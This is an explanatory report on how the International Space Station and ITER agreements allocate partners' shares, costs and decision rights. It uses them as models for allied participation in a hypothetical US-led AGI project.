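# The International Space Station and ITER as models for allied shares in a US-led AGI project

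## What contribution-based rights are and why they are discussed for AGI

Governments sometimes build things together that none of them wants to pay for alone. In one common arrangement, one state stays in charge of a large project and another supplies something the project needs, such as a laboratory, a set of magnets or a rocket launch. In return, the contributing state receives a defined right in the project, such as hours of use, a copy of the results or a vote on certain questions. These rights are contribution-based because their size and content depend on what the holder contributed. A customer, by contrast, pays for a service and receives it for as long as the seller chooses to offer it.

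The lead state is the state in charge. A partner is a government, or a group of governments acting as one, that contributes and holds rights under the agreement. Partners often contribute in kind, delivering hardware, services or staff instead of cash. The International Space Station and the fusion experiment ITER both rely heavily on in-kind contributions. Since the two projects began, their members have cut budgets, changed plans and, in Russia's case, gone to war. Researchers have recently begun to propose similar agreements for artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the United States in the lead and its allies as partners.

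### The space station and ITER

The station is a permanently crewed laboratory in low Earth orbit. It has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments acting through the European Space Agency (ESA). They work under a 1998 treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA), reproduced in full as a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Under the treaty, memoranda of understanding (MOUs) between NASA and each partner agency set the percentages and procedures. The partners build and run the station "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". American and Russian modules form its foundation, Europe and Japan added laboratories, and Canada supplied the robotic arm. A partner that brings a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a fixed share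 that goes to the partners whose infrastructure makes the laboratory usable. Europe's allocation of crew time, for instance, is 8.3%, or about 13 hours a week, according to ESA's *International Space Station legal framework*. NASA and Congress plan to operate the station until at least 2032, although a leak scare in June complicates the plan (Turner, 2026, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*).

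ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. No member leads it as the United States leads the station. By ITER's figures, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six members bear 9.1% each. Nine-tenths of the contributions reach the central ITER Organization as finished components, systems or buildings. Every member has access to all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates, whatever its contribution. The United States is a minority partner, and its project office, US ITER, advertises these terms in the title *~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science*. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 workers had installed seven of the nine modules of the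 tokamak, the doughnut-shaped vessel that confines the hot plasma, and that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

The International Space Station and ITER divide different kinds of goods. An hour of crew time spent on a European experiment is unavailable for an American one, so the station's partners need percentage shares of that time. ITER can share all its fusion data with every member, because Korea can read a data set without leaving any less of it for Japan. An AGI project would produce both kinds of goods, which is a good reason to study the two arrangements together.

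### What there would be to share in an AGI project

AGI is AI that does essentially all economically relevant cognitive work as well as the most capable humans. This is close to the definition in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one of several papers by the research group Forethought on how governments might develop AGI jointly. Another Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), uses a stricter definition, under which the system must also do this work more cheaply than people can.

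Building AGI takes compute, the processing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Like crew time on the International Space Station, compute is finite, and an agreement could divide it by the hour. Training produces model weights, the numbers that a model has learned. Weights are more like ITER's data because the holder can copy them, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without permission. However, a stolen or leaked copy of a very capable model could do great damage, while fusion results are fairly harmless even if a member is careless with them. A lead state would therefore have a good reason to keep the weights to itself.

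Users of the strongest American models normally send requests to a company's data centres instead of holding the weights themselves, so the company or its government can cut them off. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. The episode shows that foreign users can lose network access through a decision in which they have no say. It is weak evidence that the US government would single out its allies, because the suspension was temporary and also affected American users.

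The difference between a right of use and a decision right is important here. A right of use, which the station agreements call a utilization right, is an entitlement to a stated part of a facility's capacity. A decision right is a vote, a veto or sole authority over what the project does. A partner can have one with very little of the other. For example, Europe chooses who uses its own hours on the station, for any purpose that fits the treaty, while NASA is responsible for overall programme management, overall safety requirements and planning how the whole station operates.

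In an AGI project, a right of use might be a tenth of a data centre's running time, or a guaranteed volume of requests to the finished model. Decision rights would cover whether to begin a training run, who may hold the weights, and whether to release a model that testers consider dangerous. An ally with generous rights of use but no decision rights could find out only afterwards that the project had begun training a far more capable model.

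### Where things stand in December 2026

Allies have a motive to ask for a share because they cannot spend enough to catch up with the United States. US private investment in AI was almost $286 billion in 2025, and five American companies expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. For comparison, Brookings cites a European programme of large AI computing centres backed by up to €10 billion of public money. According to a count reported by South Korea's science ministry, the United States had 59 notable AI models in 2025, China had 35 and South Korea had eight.

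Allies can also contribute to a US-led project, because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, optics, wafers, high-bandwidth memory and production equipment that American AI depends on. Some of these suppliers are chokepoints, meaning that they are hard to replace in the supply chain. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Allies depend on the United States as well. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so American export rules apply to the hardware for Japan's own national effort.

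So allied countries hold some of the parts, as they did with the station. But a US-led AGI project, meaning an effort to build AGI that the United States directs and allied states join, remains hypothetical, at least as far as is publicly known. Private companies are doing the work, and the US government's main arrangement with them is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page text that formalizes industry self-regulation and that President Trump called "morally binding".

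In December, after meeting with the administration's AI task force, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines under the Accord. They pledged to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments all concern how the companies supervise their own models, and they give allied governments neither access nor a vote.

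So far, Washington has mostly offered allies American technology to buy and use. At a summit in India in February 2026, the US delegation promoted exports of "sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories, coordinates supply chains for minerals, chips and computing. In October, the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom, endorsed a "Kyoto Vision" and pledged to widen researchers' access to AI tools and computing infrastructure. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is not on the list of countries in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The Kyoto text is a declaration about science policy in general, and IANS's account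 of it includes no link between a country's access and its contributions.

An intergovernmental AGI project is still a proposal, and the detailed versions are fairly recent. The most concrete version, Forethought's, would give the United States 52% of the votes, and its author presents it as work in progress. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries "meaningful influence over only a relatively small number of decisions" and leaving daily management to the United States. Brookings recommends a related arrangement for a coalition of middle powers without US leadership, in which countries and companies that provide money, technology, energy or data receive corresponding rights to shared infrastructure and intellectual property.

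Writers on the subject have usually looked to the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN, or Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network and is the precedent Forethought prefers. The station and ITER are a better guide in one respect, because their partners contributed largely specialised hardware, which is much of what the Dutch, the Japanese and the Koreans would bring to an AGI project. However, ESA owns the European laboratory on the station and could pledge it by treaty, whereas the Dutch government can license or block exports by ASML, a private company, but has no machines of its own to contribute.

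### Four tests for a partner's share

Four questions are more useful for comparing agreements of this type than their opening language: what a share entitles its holder to, who decides, what happens if the lead state changes course, and what the partner can withhold. The opening language tends to be similar across agreements. The first article of the IGA contains the phrase "genuine partnership", and a treaty on AGI probably would too.

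An entitlement is worth most when it can be measured. A partner that is owed thirteen hours of crew time a week and receives nine can complain that it is four hours short. Station partners may also sell their allocations or barter them for goods and services, so even an unused share has some value. A right to "access to advanced AI" does not specify a quantity that a partner could measure or trade. An entitlement is also worth more if it grows with the project. The station's Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA) covers only the elements listed in its annex and gives partners no rights in capabilities that another partner adds later. This limit is tolerable for a space station because new modules are rarely added. AI developers replace their best models within months, so a right that covered only the current model would soon be obsolete.

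The formal rule for making decisions can mislead. The station's management bodies aim for consensus, but the MOUs specify what happens when consensus fails, and those fallback provisions show who has power. It also helps to ask who makes particular decisions. A station partner has real authority over a small area because it may decide design questions that concern only its own element. The equivalent in an AGI project might be control of a data centre on the partner's soil, with no say in what the lead state trains elsewhere.

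Projects like these last for decades, through many elections. The IGA makes each partner's financial obligations "subject to its funding procedures and the availability of appropriated funds", and beyond that calls for best efforts, notice and consultation. So if Congress declines to fund a promised part, the United States has not clearly broken the treaty. A station partner's recourse, meaning what it can do when others do not honour its rights, is to demand consultations between governments, go to arbitration if the other side agrees, or withdraw on one year's notice. None of these steps compels the lead state to build the part.

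The partner's remaining source of pressure is its own contribution. A contribution gives leverage if it lies on the critical path, the set of parts without which the project cannot be completed or kept running, and if the partner can still withhold it. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a lead state that depends on a part has a strong reason to secure it in advance. The space station treaty describes Canada's contribution as "an essential part" of the station and, for that stated reason, requires Canada to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian elements if Canada withdraws, including drawings, software and spare parts. Canada would receive compensation for anything it transferred, but it could not take back its robotic arm.

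Chips and chip-making machines would raise the same problem in a different form. A partner cannot easily recall a machine it has delivered, but it can refuse to supply the next one, or the parts and servicing that keep the old one working. Proponents of an allied role disagree about whether allies should make this threat openly. Forethought lists refusing to supply lithography machines among the threats that could get the United States to negotiate, along with banning citizens from working for American AI projects. Brookings argues that allies should not use their supply positions to apply pressure, since doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. The disagreement is partly tactical, because Brookings also counts mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides.

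## Space Station Freedom, 1984 to 1997: allies join an American programme

The 1998 station treaty replaced earlier agreements for a station that never flew. On 25 January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that he was directing NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade, and that NASA would invite other countries to take part. American, European, Canadian and Japanese space officials had been comparing plans since 1982, but the United States decided to issue a formal invitation only a week before the speech. *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998) describes a meeting on 18 January at which senior officials from the White House, NASA, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA made that decision without a policy paper or a formal risk assessment.

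James Beggs, then head of NASA, took the invitation to London, Bonn, Rome, Paris, Tokyo and Ottawa. He told the allies that the United States would build a "fully functional" $8 billion station by itself, and that they could add to it to make it larger and more capable.

The Europeans had already had a bad experience with a similar arrangement. In 1973 they agreed to build Spacelab, a laboratory that rode in the space shuttle's cargo bay. They would pay for the first one and give it to NASA, which promised to buy at least one more. The cost rose from about $250 million to almost $1 billion, NASA bought only one more, for $128 million, and by the early 1980s ESA could not afford to fly missions on the laboratory it had developed. Some senior European officials later told Logsdon that they had been "stupid" to accept the terms.

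When ESA's ministers accepted Reagan's invitation at Rome in January 1985, they attached conditions. Europe was to be responsible for identifiable parts of the station, have access to all the rest on non-discriminatory terms, and enjoy "maximum legal security". The ministers wanted a "genuine partnership", and NASA and ESA (1988) used that phrase in the first article of their memorandum of understanding. Canada accepted in March 1985 and Japan in April. Japan had its own reason to answer quickly. The United States had invited it into the post-Apollo programme in 1969, but by the time its government had agreed on an answer, the offer had changed and there was nothing left for Japan to join.

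The partners and NASA then spent more than two years arguing over the final agreements. Spradling's thesis *Military Use of the International Space Station*, written soon after the signing, explains that the allies wanted a formal treaty because they hoped it would protect their investments from the American budget process. NASA preferred to put the substance in agency-level memoranda, which it could control. Washington also wanted a separate government-level agreement with each partner, and gave way only in mid-1987, when the partners insisted on a single text.

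The allies got their intergovernmental agreement, but the United States treated it as an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate for ratification. Spradling concluded that this gave the partners little of the protection they had wanted, because American politics and budget decisions could still disrupt the station. The partners wanted to manage the station by consensus, while NASA wanted the last word. They agreed to seek consensus and let NASA decide when they could not reach it. Lyn Wigbels, one of NASA's negotiators, told ASK Magazine that the Japanese delegation had seen the need for this, remarking that "it's one big boat out there in space".

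The United States and 11 other nations signed a pact for the station, by then named Freedom, in September 1988. The station was expected to cost $23 billion, of which the United States was to pay two-thirds. Europe planned to contribute hardware worth $4.2 billion, Japan $2 billion and Canada $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*.

### Useful but not necessary

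Reagan had announced an American station and invited allies to join it, and NASA concluded that foreign contributions should enhance the station but stay off the critical path. *Structuring Future International Cooperation* gives the fullest account of this rule. Cline, Finarelli and their two co-authors had worked on the programme from the American, Canadian and European sides. NASA had already decided during shuttle development not to depend on other countries for critical items, and at its first station workshop, in 1981, it told planners to proceed as if the whole project were "a wholly U.S. effort".

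The rule protected the lead state. If Japan withdrew, the station would have one laboratory fewer but would otherwise work as designed, so Japan could gain little by threatening to leave. The United States was asking its allies to spend about $7 billion on contributions it had made sure were not essential.

NASA waived the rule for Canada, whose robotic arm was to help assemble the station. Cline and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely reason is that Canada had already built the shuttle's arm, and that work had won over engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center who had doubted that foreign involvement was wise. The station's arm drew on the same industrial base, which also made its cost easier to estimate. But the waiver did not leave Canada free to hold up the station, because the treaty requires it to let the United States keep using the arm if Canada withdraws.

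### Who decides what is peaceful

The most dangerous dispute in the negotiations was over military use. In 1983 the Pentagon had opposed the station, fearing it would take money from the shuttle, and NASA repeatedly assured Congress that the armed forces had no use for it. Allied governments presented the project at home as a civil one. They had some warning that the station might not stay civil. In March 1984 Beggs wrote to the Secretary of State that no military use was contemplated, but that the station would be open to any paying customer, "including DoD", for peaceful purposes, and that the partners understood this.

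In December 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that the Pentagon did want to use the station for research. Spradling thinks the main motive was to keep the station available for work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. The management dispute was probably the immediate trigger, because defence officials feared that NASA was about to agree to procedures that would let foreigners block American military work.

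The drafts that Washington sent out in early 1987 favoured the United States, which could use its share of the station's resources for national security purposes. A partner could object if this involved its own module, but had no say over what happened in an American one. The United States, however, could veto a partner's activities even in that partner's own module if it saw a threat to American foreign policy or security. In February the State Department eased tensions by confirming that the station was for peaceful purposes, although a source close to the talks said Washington still meant to keep its research options open on American elements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*.

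Both sides could accept the phrase "peaceful purposes" because they had never agreed on what it meant. The American government read the phrase, which comes from space law, as allowing any military activity that was not aggressive. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted a civil station for "exclusively peaceful purposes", which implied no military sponsorship. But by Spradling's account no partner insisted on a total ban, and even Japan had indicated that small research activities might be acceptable. ESA wanted the partners to judge each proposed use by consensus. The Pentagon refused to let up to 14 countries review its work, and according to Cline and colleagues the American negotiators knew that their government would rather lose the partners than give in.

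The partners compromised by letting each one define "peaceful purposes" for the elements it supplied. Cline and colleagues say that the governments recorded this only in side letters exchanged at the signing. Spradling, working from the final 1988 draft, finds it in Article 9 of the agreement itself and says the letters elaborate on it. Either way, the Pentagon could use the American laboratory as it liked, within international law as Washington understood it, but needed European or Japanese approval to work in their laboratories.

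This gave Europe and Japan a real veto, though only over their own modules. Canada did not get one, because its arm was part of the shared infrastructure that American military users would use too, and it had no module of its own from which to exclude them. Canada instead negotiated a right to be bought out by NASA if a disagreement on any issue could not be resolved and it wished to leave. The 1998 clause on Canadian withdrawal therefore has a forerunner that Canada itself requested, although the clause reads as a safeguard for the United States. In an AGI project, an ally that contributed only memory chips spread through American data centres would be in Canada's position, while one that hosted a data centre would be closer to Europe's.

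The Pentagon's plans turned out to be modest. In March 1988 it sent Congress a report listing 13 illustrative experiments, eight of them nearly identical to ones already approved for the shuttle. The Pentagon planned no weapons tests.

### The redesigns

The station planned in 1984 consisted of three spacecraft: a crewed base and two automated platforms, one near the base and one in polar orbit. *NASA's Space Station Program* (Smith, 2001), testimony to Congress by a specialist at its research service, describes how the plan changed. As costs grew, NASA dropped the platforms and shrank the base. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, it added a lifeboat for the crew. By December 1990 the estimate had reached $38.3 billion, which is not comparable with the original $8 billion because it includes shuttle launches and other costs. Congress still ordered another redesign, and in March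 1991 NASA presented a smaller station for $30 billion.

These cuts could remove a partner's reason for joining. The polar platform, for instance, had particularly attracted many Canadian users because Canada relies heavily on observing its territory from orbit.

Later in 1991 a House committee recommended cancelling the station, but the full House overruled it by 240 votes to 173. After taking office in January 1993, President Clinton learned that costs had grown by another $1 billion and ordered another redesign. In June, when the Freedom design had been terminated but its replacement was unfinished, the House voted 216 to 215 against ending the programme. Lawmakers attributed the result to budget-cutting and the arrival of 114 new members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993). Few of the new members probably felt bound by the Reagan administration's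 promises to Canada, Japan and Europe.

Freedom had by then cost the United States $11.2 billion. Little hardware existed and none had flown. It is unclear how much of their planned $7 billion the partners had spent, but cancellation would have left the European and Japanese laboratories with nothing to attach to. In May 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Imperiled Space Station Puts NASA at Crossroads* reported that the station's supporters were calling cancellation a cop-out on a national commitment to the partners. The station survived by one vote, so any argument that moved a single member was decisive, and the partnership may have helped to save it. If so, it helped because members cared about the country's reputation, since nothing in the 1988 agreements obliged Congress to pay.

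In Smith's chronology, NASA, the White House and Congress make all the decisions on redesign. This is thin evidence that Washington did not consult its partners, because the House committee had asked about costs and delays, not diplomacy. The handling of Russia is stronger evidence. The White House announced on 2 September 1993 that Russia would join as a partner, and the existing partners issued their joint invitation to Russia in December. They may have heard of the plan privately before the announcement, but they did not formally consent until three months after it.

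The allies changed their plans too. Europe abandoned its small spaceplane, Hermes, and a free-flying laboratory that the 1988 agreements had listed among its contributions. This left the station as Europe's only human spaceflight programme, which made a European threat to leave less believable. In 1994 a newly elected Canadian government, facing drastic cuts to reduce its deficit, "came to the brink of withdrawing", according to Cline and colleagues. They attribute this to the budget and do not suggest that Canada was bargaining. The danger to the United States was much the same either way, because Canada was the only original partner it had allowed onto the critical path.

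### Russia's entry

During the 1993 redesign, NASA had considered Russia as a supplier that would sell parts for the station and hold no rights in it. The September announcement made Russia a partner and in effect merged the two countries' station programmes. Russia agreed to build several modules, including two that form the base of the station, one of which NASA paid for. It also agreed to launch two Soyuz capsules a year as lifeboats and several Progress cargo ships a year to push the station back to its proper orbit. Members of Congress tried repeatedly but unsuccessfully to keep Russia off the critical path.

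Cline and colleagues argue that this position gave the Russians "much leverage to drive a hard bargain" and a senior role. Much of the evidence supports them. The United States had hoped for minimal changes to the 1988 agreements, but Russia proposed a list of amendments and the other partners followed with their own. The partners ended up renegotiating the agreements completely, which took about as long as the first negotiation. Russia also did not have to join Canada, Europe and Japan in reimbursing NASA for the common costs of running the station (Japan's share is 12.8%). The partners agreed instead that Russia's infrastructure and services would cover its share, an arrangement called "keep what you bring".

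Russia's leverage does not explain all of this, however. On running costs, Cline and colleagues report that the negotiators could not reliably price goods from an economy just leaving central planning, and that Russia could hardly have paid in cash anyway. A poor partner might have ended up with "keep what you bring" whether or not it was indispensable. Cline and the three colleagues also came from the American, Canadian and European side of the table, where a Russian bargain would have looked hardest.

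American foreign policy is the main rival explanation, and it accounts better for why Russia was included at all. Smith concludes that the Clinton administration's motives appear to have been diplomatic, above all to bring Russia into the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to limit the spread of ballistic missiles. Russia's decision to abide by the regime was announced on the same day as the station deal. If the United States had wanted only modules and launches, it could have bought them from a supplier, as NASA had first envisaged. Russia was valuable to the United States as a partner before the station needed any Russian parts.

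The official reason for bringing in Russia was to save money. NASA said that Russia's participation would save $2 billion and a year. Looking back, Cline and colleagues write that the initiative cost the United States money, although it allowed crews to live on the station earlier. Some claimed that Russia saved the programme in Congress by giving members a foreign-policy reason to vote for it. The record is mixed. Soon after the announcement, the Senate rejected cancellation by 19 votes, the narrowest margin in its eight votes on the question between 1991 and 1998, but the House margins widened over the following years.

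Russia's own weakness also limited its leverage, because it could not easily threaten to leave. Its economy was in a slump, and Cline and colleagues suggest that joining may have been the only way to keep its space programme alive and its engineers in work.

The explanations are compatible if they answer different questions. Foreign policy, helped by the hope of savings, best explains why the United States invited Russia and offered it the rank of partner. Dependence on Russian hardware better explains why Russia could reopen the agreements and keep its standing afterwards. Canada was also on the critical path but got no senior seat. Size and experience explain some of the difference, and the type of contribution probably mattered too. Canada would deliver an arm once, under an agreement that let the United States keep it. Russia had to send new capsules and cargo ships every year, so the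 United States needed its cooperation for as long as the station flew.

Russia kept its standing even when it failed to deliver. Senior Russian officials repeatedly promised enough money for the station, but most of these promises went unfulfilled. The first two modules reached orbit in late 1998, but no crew could stay aboard without a shuttle present until Russia supplied the third, Zvezda, which provides living quarters and steering. NASA drew up contingency plans, then waited 19 months for Zvezda. It also began work on its own propulsion module to reduce its reliance on Russian cargo ships, but had cancelled it by 2001.

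## The 1998 space station agreements: how shares and decisions are allocated

The renegotiation that followed Russia's entry ended in Washington on 29 January 1998, when fifteen governments signed the IGA. Under Article 1 of the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, each partner that supplies flight hardware acquires "certain rights to use the Space Station" and takes part in managing it. The text contains no percentages, and the amounts are set out in lower-level agreements.

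### Three layers of agreement

The IGA binds governments. Under it, NASA signed four MOUs with the European, Canadian and Russian space agencies and with the government of Japan. Implementing arrangements under the MOUs settle particular transactions. Each layer is subject to the one above it. For example, Article 9 of the IGA lets Europe keep the use of its laboratory, Columbus, Europe's MOU sets its share of that use at 51%, and an implementing arrangement of October 1997 covers what Europe would give NASA for launching the laboratory.

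NASA is a party to every MOU, and the negotiators agreed in December 1996 that it must also be a party to every implementing arrangement. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, by the ESA lawyers Ferrazzani and Farand, compares the result to a wheel with NASA as the hub. A commitment between Europe and Japan passes through NASA, and the bilateral MOUs created even the boards on which all five agencies sit. Several partners have made bilateral deals without NASA, but these fall outside the three layers and their legal standing is less certain.

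The structure also protects the smaller partners. If a provision in one MOU reflects a right that another agency holds, nobody may amend it without that agency's written consent. For example, NASA and Japan could not agree on their own to reduce Europe's share.

It was unclear at first whether the MOUs were legally binding, because governments often treat such documents as only political and moral commitments. Farand (1999), in *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)*, concluded that the station MOUs had probably become international agreements because they are so closely tied to the IGA. The later article with Ferrazzani reports that the partner states generally accepted this. The drafters still marked the MOUs as lower in rank than the IGA by writing "will" in the MOUs and "shall" in the IGA.

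The treaty was not in force for Europe during most of the station's construction. The IGA took effect for the European partner only in early 2007, and the MOU between NASA and ESA in January 2008, days before Europe's Columbus laboratory flew. Until then, Europe relied on a one-page arrangement in which most of the signatories promised to apply the IGA as far as their domestic law allowed. Europe built its laboratory under this arrangement, which suggests that legal force mattered less to it than the shared interest in finishing the station.

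### What a partner owns

Under Articles 5 and 6 of the IGA, each partner registers and owns the elements it provides, and keeps jurisdiction over them and over crew members who are its nationals. For example, ESA explains that patent law treats an invention made in Kibo, the Japanese laboratory, as made in Japan, although a European inventor who worked there could file for a patent anywhere. A partner that owns a module does not automatically own the data that other partners' researchers produce in it.

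Owning a station module gives a partner less control than owning a similar facility on the ground would. The owner must give the other partners access in line with their allocations, and it cannot transfer the module to a country outside the partnership unless the others agree. Europe's Columbus module also depends on the rest of the station for power and cooling, so Europe could not run experiments in it if that supply stopped.

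### Racks, power and crew time

The allocation rules are in Article 8.3 of NASA's memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the European Space Agency, and the other three MOUs repeat them. The partners first set aside whatever the station needs to keep running, which the MOU calls housekeeping, and then apply the percentage shares to what remains.

The 1998 agreements divide both the space for experiments, mostly in standard cabinets called racks, and the resources that experiments consume. At the start, the partners chose to ration only power and crew time. All partners could use cooling, data handling and spacewalks without an allocation.

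Europe and Japan each keep 51% of their own laboratory. NASA receives 46.7% of each and Canada receives 2.3%, in return for the infrastructure they provide. NASA keeps 97.7% of its own laboratory space and gives the other 2.3% to Canada. Outside the Russian part of the station, NASA receives 76.6% of the power and crew time, Japan 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%.

Suppose that the American, European and Japanese laboratories each had ten equal racks. The partners would hold the following:

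| Partner | Racks in American laboratory | Racks in European laboratory | Racks in Japanese laboratory | Total racks | Share of power and crew time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA | 9.77 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 19.11 | 76.6% |
| Europe | 0 | 5.10 | 0 | 5.10 | 8.3% |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 12.8% |
| Canada | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 2.3% |

The real laboratories are not identical, but Columbus does hold ten active racks, with five each for ESA and NASA, according to Wikipedia's *Columbus (ISS module)*. Canada is entitled to the "equivalent" of 2.3%, so it presumably takes its share as time in another partner's rack or trades it.

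In this example, Europe gets 17% of the racks but only 8.3% of the power and crew time. NASA has about two and a half times as much of both per rack as Europe. A rack is of little use without power and an astronaut to tend it, so the 51% figure makes Europe's position look better than it is. An ally could face the same problem in a shared data centre if it negotiated hard for floor space but got little electricity to go with it.

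Each partner's allocation of power and crew time is not tied to a particular module. Europe may use its 8.3% for an experiment in Columbus or in room it has obtained elsewhere on the station. It also chooses its own users. Each partner submits a plan for its allocation five years ahead. Approval is automatic if the plan stays within the allocation and does not conflict with another partner's plan, subject to the IGA's rules on peaceful purposes and outside users.

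The MOU does not show how the negotiators arrived at the percentages. The stated basis for NASA's large share is its infrastructure and its role in managing the programme and integrating the parts. Spending alone does not explain the other partners' shares. In 1988 Europe planned to contribute hardware worth about twice Japan's, yet its share of power and crew time is about two-thirds of Japan's. Europe later dropped some of that hardware, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Fixed percentages benefit a partner because nobody can reopen them each year by disputing what a laboratory is worth.

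The percentages do not fix the size of the total, which for crew places depended on what NASA built. The MOU planned for a crew of seven. Russia would have three places, and the other partners would divide the remaining four in the same proportions as power. Europe's 8.3% of four places is about a third of a place, so if crews changed every six months, it could send someone about every year and a half. Japan could do so about once a year and Canada about every five and a half years. But the crew could grow from three to seven only after NASA had supplied a habitation module and a rescue vehicle. Until then, the MOU gave half of the crew places to NASA and half to Russia, with adjustments to follow as the other partners' rights began.

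Partners also had to wait to use their shares. Europe could use its share only after its Columbus laboratory was attached and working. Under NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with the Canadian Space Agency, Canada could start using its share when the station's robotic arm passed its checks in orbit. Columbus was due to launch in October 2002 but went up on the shuttle in February 2008. Europe waited more than five extra years for its main entitlement, partly because the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 slowed construction.

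### Sharing the running costs

Each partner pays for operating its own modules and for its own experiments, including their transport to orbit. The partners share the costs of running the station as a whole, such as control centres and the launch of crew and supplies, which the MOU calls common system operations costs. NASA, Japan, Europe and Canada divide their part of these costs in the same proportions as power and crew time. If their part were $1 billion in some year, Japan would owe $128 million, Europe $83 million and Canada $23 million. No partner may charge the others for the cost of developing a module.

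Europe does reasonably well under this rule because its share of the costs is based on its small share of power, not its larger share of racks. But its allocation also brings continuing costs. In 1999 Farand expected the programme for operating and using Europe's part of the station to take about 11% of ESA's annual budget, with close to two-thirds of that going to operations. Some member states were uneasy about paying for years to keep the right to use a laboratory they had already paid to develop.

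The MOU encourages partners to pay their share of the common costs in services. ESA can supply staff or fly cargo, for example, and NASA will count the value against what ESA owes. ESA still owes any amount the services do not cover. The Multilateral Coordination Board, the partners' senior management body, approves a ceiling on the common costs. It can also raise the ceiling, so the smaller partners have some protection against rising costs but no guarantee.

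### Russia's separate account

These percentages do not apply to the Russian modules. Under the "keep what you bring" rule, Russia does not reimburse NASA for common costs and keeps all the laboratory space, power and other resources it provides, apart from specified exchanges with NASA. NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency also gives Russia the working time of three of the seven crew members.

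The rule let the partners avoid arguing over the value of Russia's hardware. Farand explains that it was based on the assumption that Russia's infrastructure earned it up to 100% of the use of its own modules. The original partners kept their agreed percentages because Russia was left out of the calculation.

The headline figures therefore describe shares of only part of the station. With a crew of seven, Europe's 8.3% of four places is 4.7% of the whole crew. Japan has 7.3%, Canada has 1.3%, and NASA and Russia have about 43% or 44% each.

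Terms that let each partner keep what it contributes are attractive to a partner that could operate alone, because it does not have to trust anyone's valuation. Russia's modules, for example, included living quarters, propulsion and their own power supply. Europe would have gained little from the same terms, because its laboratory had almost no resources of its own.

### Paying in hardware

Partners that barter or sell part of their allocations set the terms themselves and keep any revenue. For example, Canada supplied a system that shields experiments from vibration in ESA's fluid science laboratory, and received 5% of ESA's time in that facility. Canada has no laboratory of its own, so the trade gave it a place to use its 2.3% allocation, which must cover the resources it uses there.

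Europe's largest barter was for the launch of Columbus. The MOU requires Europe to reimburse NASA for the shuttle flight and allows it to do so in goods and services. ESA agreed to provide two Nodes, the modules that connect other parts of the station, along with freezers, spares and software support. Europe built the Nodes, but they count as American elements and give Europe no rights of use.

On its public page about the legal framework, ESA describes its 51% of Columbus as obtained from NASA through a barter for shuttle transport. The MOU instead contains two separate transactions. In one, Europe keeps 51% because it provided the laboratory, and gives up 49% in return for power and other infrastructure. In the other, it provides the Nodes and the other equipment in exchange for the launch. The difference matters to anyone copying the model because, under the MOU, Europe's right to its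 own laboratory comes from building it rather than from a trade with NASA.

Barter appealed to European governments because money that would have gone to NASA went to European companies instead. Veldhuyzen and Grifoni, who both worked for ESA, estimated in *No Exchange of Funds* (1999) that ESA's barters had brought European industry more than €300 million of additional, technically demanding work. They cautioned that a final balance would have to wait until the projects were complete. Barter also fixed the price of the launch in advance, but not the date, and ESA lists exposure to the other side's schedule as the main drawback.

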